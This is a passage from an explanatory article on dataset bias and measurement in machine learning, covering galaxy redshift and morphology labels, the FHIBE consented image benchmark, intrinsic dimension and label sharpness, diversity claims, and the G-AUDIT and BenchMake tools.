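| GalaxiesML | TransferZ | 0.0217 | 14.8% |
| TransferZ | TransferZ | 0.0029 | 7.7% |
| Both | GalaxiesML | 0.0006 | 4.9% |
| Both | TransferZ | 0.0019 | 8.3% |

The goal for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's sky survey is a bias below 0.003. The network trained on GalaxiesML easily met this goal on galaxies like those it had trained on, but its bias on TransferZ, a broader sample, was seven times that limit. The bias on TransferZ was also 127 times the bias on GalaxiesML, but this ratio is a less useful measure because the bias on GalaxiesML was almost zero.

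Some of the gap may come from the labels. TransferZ's redshifts have a median error of 0.033, more than 100 times that of redshifts measured from spectra. When Soriano and colleagues tested the network only on TransferZ's bright galaxies, the outlier rate fell to about its level on GalaxiesML, but the bias was still about 25 times as high. Most of the outliers therefore seem to occur because the galaxies are faint, while part of the bias could come from a systematic offset between the two kinds of label. That offset would also make the network trained on both datasets look better than it is, because its training data included TransferZ's kind of label.

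TransferZ isn't a random sample either. The team started with 670,053 galaxies and kept about 18%, those whose redshifts looked reliable. They also removed galaxies with very bright, active centres, such as quasars. Networks trained on TransferZ then misidentified many of the quasars in GalaxiesML as nearby galaxies.

Weighting can correct part of the selection bias. Kremer and colleagues describe a method that places galaxies in a space whose axes are their brightnesses in different filters. It draws a sphere around each training galaxy, just large enough to reach its $K$th nearest neighbour in the training set, and counts the galaxies from the target population inside. If the sphere contains 10 training galaxies and 40 target galaxies, the weight is $40/10$, or 4.

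This works only if galaxies with the same colours and brightness have the same redshifts whether or not they have a spectrum. Suppose half the galaxies of a certain colour have a redshift of 0.4 and half of 1.6, and spectra give a usable redshift for 90% of the first group but 30% of the second. The true average is 1.0, but the average in the training set is 0.7. Both groups look the same in the filters, so they get the same weight and the error remains. Newman and Gruen's *Photometric Redshifts for Next-Generation Surveys* (2022) reports that selection effects of all kinds can shift the estimated mean redshift by up to about 0.05. In the simulations of *Galaxy Distribution Incompleteness Testing Using Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), discarding the regions with few spectra did not remove all of the bias.

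Spectra can also give wrong redshifts, such as when an astronomer mistakes one spectral line for another. According to *Spectroscopic Needs for Imaging Dark Energy Experiments* (2013), a fall of about 2% in the share of correct redshifts can increase the resulting bias in a key property of dark energy more than fivefold. Astronomers can use only the more certain redshifts, but this excludes more kinds of galaxy from the training set. ImageNet's workers faced a similar choice with unclear pictures.

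### When people supply the labels

No instrument directly measures whether a galaxy is a spiral, with visible arms, or a smooth elliptical. The Galaxy Zoo project therefore asked online volunteers to classify images of 893,212 objects. More than 100,000 people took part, and each image received 38 classifications on average, according to *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026).

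Averaging many votes removes individual slips but not errors that everyone makes. In a distant galaxy the arms blur, so volunteers confidently call many spirals elliptical. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, stress that this comes from the limits of the images and would also affect professionals. They correct for it by comparing galaxies of the same true size and luminosity at different distances. If $R_{\text{near}}$ is the ratio of ellipticals to spirals among the nearest of these galaxies and $R_{\text{far}}$ is the ratio at the distance in question, each distant galaxy's ratio of votes becomes

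$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{elliptical}}}{p_{\text{spiral}}}\right)_{\text{corrected}} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{elliptical}}}{p_{\text{spiral}}}\right)_{\text{raw}} \times \frac{R_{\text{near}}}{R_{\text{far}}}.$$

If the ratio of elliptical to spiral votes is 0.5 for nearby galaxies and 2 for distant ones, the correction divides the distant galaxies' ratios by four. A distant galaxy with two elliptical votes for every spiral vote then has one elliptical vote for every two spiral votes.

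The correction assumes that the true mix of galaxies is the same at all distances in the survey. Since distant galaxies appear as they were long ago, the method would also erase part of any real change over time. It needs a redshift for each galaxy, so correcting the human labels depends on an instrument's measurement. *Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classification and Citizen Science* (2011) describes the labels as reliable below a redshift of 0.08 and reports a strong drift towards "elliptical" beyond it. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021), from a later round of the project, reports that a similar correction worked for most questions but overcorrected two, including the basic one of whether a galaxy is smooth.

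The volunteers also reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals. A real excess would be remarkable, so *Galaxy Zoo* (Land et al., 2008) checked it using mirror images of some of the galaxies. Mirroring should have reversed a real excess, but volunteers favoured "anticlockwise" whether or not the images were mirrored, so most of the excess came from their bias. They also cast about 3% fewer votes for spirals during the test, apparently because they were being more careful.

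Experts also disagree about labels. Porter and Scaife (2023), in *Combining astrophysical datasets with CRUMB*, merged four datasets of radio galaxies, which astronomers sort by whether their radio emission is brightest near the centre or towards the outer ends. The result, CRUMB, has 2,100 galaxies. Of the 541 that appeared in more than one of the original datasets, 64 had labels that differed in some way and 15 had labels that contradicted each other. CRUMB gives every galaxy one basic label for ordinary use and a second that lists its label in each original dataset, so users can leave out the disputed galaxies or study them.

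Disagreement among annotators is only a rough guide to how ambiguous an image is. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) examined another set of labels, averaging 4.7 per image, and found that annotators tended to put unclear galaxies in the same class. If five annotators are all unsure about an image and all choose that class, their labels agree even though the image is ambiguous.

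### Networks that learn the patch of sky

Galaxies should look much the same in every direction, so a galaxy's position in the sky should not help distinguish a spiral from an elliptical. In 2022, Dhar and Shamir tested whether neural networks learn the position anyway in *Systematic biases when using deep neural networks for annotating large catalogs*. They trained one network on spirals from sky region A and ellipticals from region B, and another on the reverse. Both networks then classified the same 6,000 test galaxies from each region, exactly half of them spirals.

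| Training galaxies | Called spiral in region A | Called spiral in region B |
|---|---|---|
| Spirals from A, ellipticals from B | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Spirals from B, ellipticals from A | 42.9% | 50.2% |

An astronomer who used the second network to catalogue the sky would find that the share of spirals was seven percentage points higher in region B than in region A, and might conclude that the universe differs by direction. Using the first network, the astronomer would find a smaller difference, with the higher share in region A.

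Dhar and Shamir think the networks learned something about the background, but they could not identify what caused the effect. One difference is that region A has about twice as many stars as region B. If a network recognised the region, it should also have been biased towards spirals in region B when its training spirals came from there, but the table shows no such bias. In a second sky survey, the effect again appeared clearly in only one of the two regions. The labels came from an earlier automatic classifier, which could also have introduced regional differences.

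The design was also deliberately extreme, since few astronomers would take all their spirals from one place and all their ellipticals from another. But in a catalogue of millions of galaxies, even a bias of a fraction of a point would look like a statistically significant discovery.

### Two differences at once

In LAION, men make up a disproportionate share of the people pictured beside crime-related words. GalaxiesML has no such stereotypes because galaxy images contain no people, not because the dataset was curated. Even a careless web scrape of galaxy pictures would lack them. The same is true of simulated universes and BioBench's plankton images.

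The scraped and scientific datasets differ in both their subjects and how they were collected. Separating the effects of these differences would require holding the subject fixed and comparing scraped pictures of people with curated ones.

Galaxy data show that models can learn shortcuts even from curated datasets. Dhar and Shamir's networks linked a galaxy's shape to its patch of sky, much as a model trained on skewed portraits may link anger to men. The consequences are very different, because the portrait model's mistakes can harm the people it misclassifies.

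### A curated dataset of people

The closest thing to the missing comparison is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All 1,981 people agreed to this use and can withdraw later without losing their payment, in which case the team tries to replace their pictures. Bystanders had not agreed, so the team painted over them with an image generator and checked each result by hand.

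FHIBE's participants stated their own age, pronouns and ancestry. In the audits of LAION, programs guessed such attributes from faces, and two of them disagreed by about ten percentage points on the share of men. For pronouns, a person's own answer is the ground truth. FHIBE also records the pose, lighting, camera and visible parts of the body, so researchers can look for the causes of differences between groups.

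On FHIBE, programs that detect people were more accurate for darker skin, but on FACET, a dataset collected without the subjects' consent, they were more accurate for lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one of these programs depended heavily on how much of the body was visible. Among photographs that showed most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. This subset has fewer pictures, which makes a real difference harder to detect, but the result suggests that the findings on the two datasets differed partly because the datasets contain different poses. The team also found that a face detector did worse for people who use "he", and traced part of the gap to baldness.

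They also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. Given a choice of descriptions, CLIP assigned the gender-neutral one a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2 sometimes answered a neutral question about someone's occupation with "drug dealer" or "prostitute". When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

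CLIP also predicted rural surroundings more often for these two groups. That alone is weak evidence of a stereotype, since participants in some countries may have taken more of their pictures in the countryside. A more convincing test covered only the person in each picture. CLIP then became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at outdoor ones, so it had apparently been treating the person as a sign of an outdoor scene. The effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

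FHIBE's selection is also skewed. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe, a deliberate reversal of the usual imbalance. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine pictures or fewer. If a model is right on seven of nine pictures, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 40% and 97%. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups of at least ten people when looking for the best and worst results. The photographs are also less varied than scraped ones, with people usually near the centre and close to the camera. Many models scored higher on them than on scraped test sets.

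Unlike scraping, paying participants created an incentive for fraud. The recruiting firms offered more for hard-to-find groups, which gave people a reason to submit pictures of somebody else. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people online and found 14 of them, or 3.5%. Any fraudulent submission undermines both the consent and the labels, because the person pictured neither agreed to take part nor supplied the "self-reported" ancestry. Removing the suspicious images also changed the mix of people in the dataset, since those images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin.

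Xiang and colleagues collected 28,703 images and kept 10,318. They paid about $308,500 for the images, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and the data platform. The total is roughly $74 per image in the final dataset, excluding the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it.

Even FHIBE cannot show whether curation removes stereotypes from models. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the dataset was built to evaluate models. The models tested on it had learned from other data. A direct test would train the same network on curated and on scraped pictures of people and compare the results. At $10.75 per image, a curated collection as large as LAION-400M would cost about $4.4 billion, so any such experiment will have to use far fewer pictures than CLIP did.

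## Measuring the characteristics of a dataset

Pictures of paid participants, like those in FHIBE, cost too much to replace the large scraped collections, so researchers will go on using datasets whose generating process they don't know. They can at least measure what these datasets contain. *Measuring Data* (2022) proposes this as a task in its own right and compares it to measuring length or density in physics. A datasheet contains only what a dataset's makers knew and wrote down, whereas anyone who has the images can repeat a measurement years later.

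### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its examples vary locally. For the hearts in dSprites, the simulated dataset of simple shapes, it is 4, because the hearts differ only in horizontal position, vertical position, size and orientation, even though each picture has thousands of pixels. Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of photographs, so researchers estimate it from the distances between pictures. To compute a distance, they usually subtract one picture's pixel values from another's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

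The estimate relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat sheet the number rises fourfold, and in $d$ dimensions by a factor of $2^d$. If a picture's $k$th nearest neighbour is at distance $T_k$, the chance that a given closer neighbour lies within a fraction $u$ of that distance is therefore $u^d$. Writing $T_j$ for the distance to the $j$th nearest neighbour, the logarithm of $T_k/T_j$ then averages $1/d$ over the closer neighbours.

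An estimator that Levina and Bickel published in 2004 works backwards from this. For each of $N$ pictures, it finds the distances $T_1,\dots,T_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, takes the logarithm of $T_k/T_j$ for each neighbour but the last, averages these over all the pictures, and inverts the result:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{m_1+\dots+m_N}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\ln(T_k/T_1)+\dots+\ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}{k-1},$$

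where $m_i$ is the average logarithm for picture $i$, calculated from that picture's own distances.

If a picture's four nearest neighbours are at distances 5, 7, 9 and 10, the natural logarithms of 10/5, 10/7 and 10/9 average 0.385, and the reciprocal gives a dimension of about 2.6. If the distances are 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10, the average is 0.059 and the dimension is about 17. The second estimate is higher because nearly all the volume of a sphere in many dimensions is close to its surface, so neighbours tend to be about equally far away.

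### Label sharpness

Intrinsic dimension ignores the labels. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, added a measure of how quickly labels change between similar images, which they call label sharpness. With labels $y$ of 0 or 1, they estimate it as

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert},$$

where the bottom of the fraction is the distance between two images. The top is 1 for a pair with different labels and 0 for any other pair. Label sharpness is therefore one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. Konz and Mazurowski calculate it from 1,000 images, half from each class. A photograph of a truck differs from one of a cat nearly everywhere, but a small tumour may be the only difference between two breast scans, so they expected medical images to have sharper labels.

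Because the result depends on a single pair, one labelling error can determine it. ImageNet, for example, contains some identical images under different labels. If a sample included such a pair, the distance would be zero and the sharpness infinite. A high value can therefore mean that the classes are hard to tell apart or that an image is mislabelled.

### Radiology images and everyday photographs

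Konz and Mazurowski compared seven public radiology datasets with ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The medical tasks included finding tumours in brain and breast scans, bleeding in the brain, and fluid around the lungs. Every task had two classes, and for the four non-medical datasets they picked the classes at random. They trained six convolutional networks on between 500 and 1,750 images until each fitted all its training images, then tested them on 750 others.

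Intrinsic dimension varied within both the medical and non-medical groups, but the medical datasets typically had a sharpness of about $2.5\times10^{-4}$, compared with $1\times10^{-4}$ for the others. Within each group, networks tended to make larger errors on datasets with a higher intrinsic dimension. For the same intrinsic dimension and number of training images, they did much worse on the medical datasets.

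The sharpness values can't be on the scale the paper describes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most 388 apart, so no sharpness could be below 0.0026. The values would make sense if pixel values ranged from 0 to 255. If all the datasets used the same scale, the ratio of 2.5 between the groups still holds.

To explain the networks' errors, Konz and Mazurowski start from a bound that Bahri and colleagues derived in 2021. With more training images, a test image's nearest training image gets closer, and its typical distance shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. The network is right about that training image. On the way to the test image, the true label can change by at most the sharpness times the distance, and the network's answer is limited in the same way by a sharpness of its own, which Konz and Mazurowski argue approaches that of the labels. For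 large $N$, the average test error $L$ therefore satisfies roughly

$$L \le C\,K\,N^{-1/d},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant. Ten times more data multiplies the bound by $10^{-1/10}$, or about 0.79, when $d$ is 10, and by about 0.89 when $d$ is 20. Halving the bound takes about a thousand times more data in the first case and a million times more in the second. Labels that are 2.5 times as sharp raise it by a factor of 2.5 whatever the amount of data.

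An upper bound limits how large the error can be, but the actual error may be anywhere below it and may fall much faster. In Konz and Mazurowski's results, for example, two CIFAR-10 classes and the chest X-rays in CheXpert have similar dimensions, about 15 to 17. Going from 1,000 to 9,250 training images lowers the bound by about 13%, but the six networks' test losses fell by 69 to 89% on CIFAR-10 and by 10 to 43% on the X-rays. The ratio of X-ray loss to CIFAR-10 loss rose from between 0.7 and 2.5, depending on the network, to between 3.5 and 7.3. It would have stayed the same if sharpness simply multiplied the error.

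Comparing two tasks on the same images should be simpler, because $N$ and $d$ are the same for both. In a set of brain scans, the sharpness was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ for detecting any bleeding and $1.45\times10^{-4}$ for detecting one particular type, which suggests that the second task is easier. All six networks were more accurate on the second task (80 to 85%) than on the first (73 to 76%). Konz and Mazurowski write that all six also had a lower loss on it, which is what the bound describes, but their table shows a higher loss for two of them.

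Konz and Mazurowski suggest that label sharpness might explain why medical images are harder to learn from, but they acknowledge that other factors could be responsible. Including label sharpness made their formula fit the errors better for every network. With only eleven datasets, though, almost any quantity that is higher for the medical ones by a similar factor would have improved the fit. A set of skin photographs gives the idea some further support, because its label sharpness is near the top of the non-medical range and the networks' errors on it fell between those for the medical and non-medical groups.

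Their results on deliberate attacks are a reason for doubt. They expected networks to be easier to mislead with tiny changes to the pixels if the training labels were sharper. Across all eleven datasets, sharpness correlated with the damage from such attacks, with coefficients between 0.18 and 0.77. Among the four non-medical datasets, every correlation was negative, from −0.24 to −0.66. Four datasets are too few to establish the opposite pattern, but the overall correlation may largely reflect the difference between medical and other images.

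### Sample size, resolution and distance

Tests on shapes of known dimension show that estimates can be too high or too low. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) used 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional mathematical shapes. As the number of neighbours $k$ grew, the nearest-neighbour estimates settled above 6 for one shape and below 6 for the other. In the tests of *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), bias and variance shrank for every estimator as the sample grew from 200 to 10,000 points.

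*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the number of examples needed to estimate a dimension grows exponentially with that dimension. Estimates from smaller samples tend to be too low, so the paper treats them as lower bounds. Konz and Mazurowski's estimates, from at most 1,750 images, are probably too low as well.

The error in these estimates can vary enough to put them in the wrong order, which matters more than a uniform underestimate would. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that a network layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through it if the layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, as is the case in nearly all neural networks. But the usual estimates rise in the early layers of both image and language models. This result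 concerns data inside networks, so it doesn't refute comparisons between image datasets, but it does mean that a higher estimate doesn't guarantee a higher dimension.

Sharpness also depends on sample size, because a larger sample is likely to contain a closer pair of images from different classes. If the classes have no gap between them and the dimension is 20, ten times as many images would raise the sharpness by about 25%. Konz and Mazurowski report that 1,000 images were enough for a stable estimate, but growth this slow would be easy to miss.

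Konz and Mazurowski found that image size barely affected their estimates of dimension between 32 by 32 and 512 by 512 pixels. Size does affect sharpness, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, which roughly doubles the distances between images and halves the sharpness. Resizing multiplied the sharpness of all their datasets by about the same constant, so sharpness values are comparable only if they were measured on images of the same size.

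Pixel distance is also a crude measure of similarity. Moving a dog slightly to the left can change more pixels than replacing it with a cat of the same colour. Researchers can instead compare the vectors that a network such as CLIP produces, but the result depends on what that network has learned.

### A pattern that photographs share with random numbers

Some measurements give nearly the same result for very different datasets. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) studied how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across a dataset's images. These values form the covariance matrix, which can be broken down into independent patterns, such as "top brighter than bottom". The matrix's eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each pattern.

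Levi and Oz sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest for MNIST, CIFAR-10, a small version of ImageNet, a set of clothing pictures and a set of celebrity faces. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, all five datasets followed a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5. For the clothing pictures $\alpha$ was about 0.25, so the hundredth pattern had about an eighteenth as much variation as the tenth. For pure noise $\alpha$ is about −1, which makes all the patterns equally strong. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes this contrast as an indication of how much structure real images have.

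But Levi and Oz also produced the same power law with random numbers drawn from bell curves and correlated in a simple way. Even the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues matched that of the real datasets. In *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023), they also found a single power law for turbulent flows. Digits, faces, turbulence and correlated random numbers come from different processes, so the power law cannot identify the process behind a dataset. Levi and Oz say the source of the structure in real images is not evident.

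The covariance matrix also leaves out most of what people see in a picture. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same random way would make the objects unrecognisable but leave the eigenvalues unchanged.

### Measuring diversity

Dataset makers often call their data diverse, and readers may take this to mean that nothing important is missing. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviews 135 image and text datasets whose makers present them as more diverse than others. Only 52.9% explicitly justify the need for diverse data. Makers also use the word "diverse" to mean very different things. For example, of two datasets that claim diverse weather, one uses three weather categories and the other uses nine.

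Zhao and colleagues recommend a procedure from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstract qualities. A dataset's makers should define the kind of diversity they want, choose something observable to count, and then test whether the measurement is reliable and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures the intended quality. They can check reliability by collecting data again with the same method. For 48.5% of the datasets, the makers relied on how well a model performed, which Zhao and colleagues consider a poor test of diversity because a model can also improve by learning shortcuts.

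They apply this to SA-1B, a collection of 11 million photographs that its makers claim is more geographically diverse than earlier datasets. The makers defined most of their measures clearly, but they inferred each photograph's country from place names in its caption, where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. They also did not publish their instructions to the photographers. Counting countries hides differences within each country.

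Automatic diversity scores, like other distances between images, depend on the network that turns images into vectors. Zhao and colleagues point out this dependence and recommend trying several networks. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) suggests checking whether a measure can distinguish datasets already known to differ in diversity. Simulated datasets would suit this check well, because their makers can set the amount of variety.

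Zhao and colleagues also suggest training a model on one dataset and testing it on another, and taking similar performance as a sign that the datasets have similar distributions. This suggestion is less convincing, because two datasets that leave out the same kinds of picture could pass the test.

### Searching medical data for shortcuts

Specific questions about a dataset are often easier to answer than general ones. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics, one that treated mainly high-risk patients and one with far fewer cancer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler in the picture, so a model could learn to predict cancer from the camera or the ruler.

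Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published their study in 2026. In the preprint, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, define two quantities for each recorded attribute $A$, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$:

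$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose two clinics contribute equally many photographs, and 60% of one clinic's and 20% of the other's show cancer. The uncertainty about the label is 0.97 bits for someone who doesn't know the clinic and 0.85 bits on average for someone who does, so knowing the clinic removes about 13% of it. G-AUDIT also adjusts this quantity for chance and for the number of categories.

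Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network on part of the data and have it predict the attribute for the rest, repeating this with different parts held out until every image has a prediction. If the disease changes the image, they train separate networks for healthy and diseased patients so that a network can't predict the attribute by recognising the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both its utility and its detectability are high.

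They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

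The top three attributes are unrelated to the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size can be a proxy for the camera or the clinic. They had first resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the networks must have recognised the original size from traces in the picture, much as Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks did.

To measure how much damage a shortcut could do, they gave the images an artificial mark that was as closely related to the label as the real attributes were. They trained a model on these images and tested it on others where the mark indicated the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because the mark was always visible and always misleading in the test.

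The second test was to recognise stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 excerpts from health records. For two of the three kinds of language, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But specialty is closely related to both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

G-AUDIT cannot determine which attributes are improper. Age, for example, may be a genuine risk factor for skin cancer, and Drenkow and colleagues say that experts still have to judge the flagged attributes. They also expect G-AUDIT to automatically find problems that researchers previously found by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays, but it could do this only if somebody had recorded which images have a watermark. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that produced 40%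 more false positives when clinicians' skin markings were visible. The ISIC attributes in the table include neither markings nor rulers, so the audit could detect them only indirectly. For scraped photographs of people, most attributes would have to come from programs like those that gave conflicting results for the faces in LAION-5B.

There is good evidence that the method works for recorded attributes. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version for images only, tested it on datasets with artificial marks, so the right answer was known. The method reliably found nearly invisible marks.

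### Test sets made of extreme cases

Measurements can also determine how a dataset is split. Barnard (2025), in *BenchMake*, presents a program that turns any scientific dataset into a benchmark by putting its most extreme examples into the test set. The program writes the data as a table $X$ with one row per example and looks for two smaller tables with

$$X \approx WH,$$

where no entry is negative. Each row of $H$ is an "archetype", an extreme example that need not exist in the data, and $W$ gives the mixture of archetypes that best reproduces each real example. The program finds as many archetypes as the test set should have examples, and picks the closest unused real example for each. Anyone who runs it on the same data should get the same split.

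Barnard tested BenchMake on ten public datasets from several sciences. On eight of them, a standard model did worse on BenchMake's test set than on a random test set. For chest X-rays, one measure of the distance between test and training images was 0.187, compared with 0.008 for a random split. For molecules written as strings of text, the statistical measures showed no difference between BenchMake's split and a random one.

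The selection rule for such a test set is completely known, which is an advantage over most benchmarks, but the score does not estimate accuracy in any population. If extreme cases make up 2% of what a model encounters, and it gets 70% of these and 95% of the others right, its accuracy in use is 94.5%, but it scores 70% on a test set of extreme cases. Barnard describes the harder splits as a better test of real-world performance, which would be true only for users who mostly encounter unusual cases.

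Some extreme examples may also be faulty. For instance, most of the unusual objects that Sreejith and colleagues found in a sky survey were artefacts. Someone should therefore look through a BenchMake test set before treating a model's failures on it as real mistakes.

### People and pictures that are missing

All these methods use only the examples in the dataset, so they cannot show whether a kind of picture is rare in the population or was unlikely to be included.

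Even a large omission can leave a measurement unchanged. If someone removes every dSprites picture with a heart in its left half, the remaining hearts still vary in the same four ways, so their intrinsic dimension is still 4.

The same is true of G-AUDIT's utility. In a dataset where every patient has light skin, the utility of skin colour is zero, because an attribute that never varies can't predict anything. The value of 0.000 for ISIC therefore doesn't show that a model trained on ISIC would work equally well for all patients.

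Finding out who is missing from a dataset requires information from outside it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing a test set with the population it should represent, and notes that detecting bias in the whole set requires a good estimate of that population. A hospital can compare the ages and diagnoses in its test set with the records of all its patients, but nobody has comparable records for the photographs on the web.
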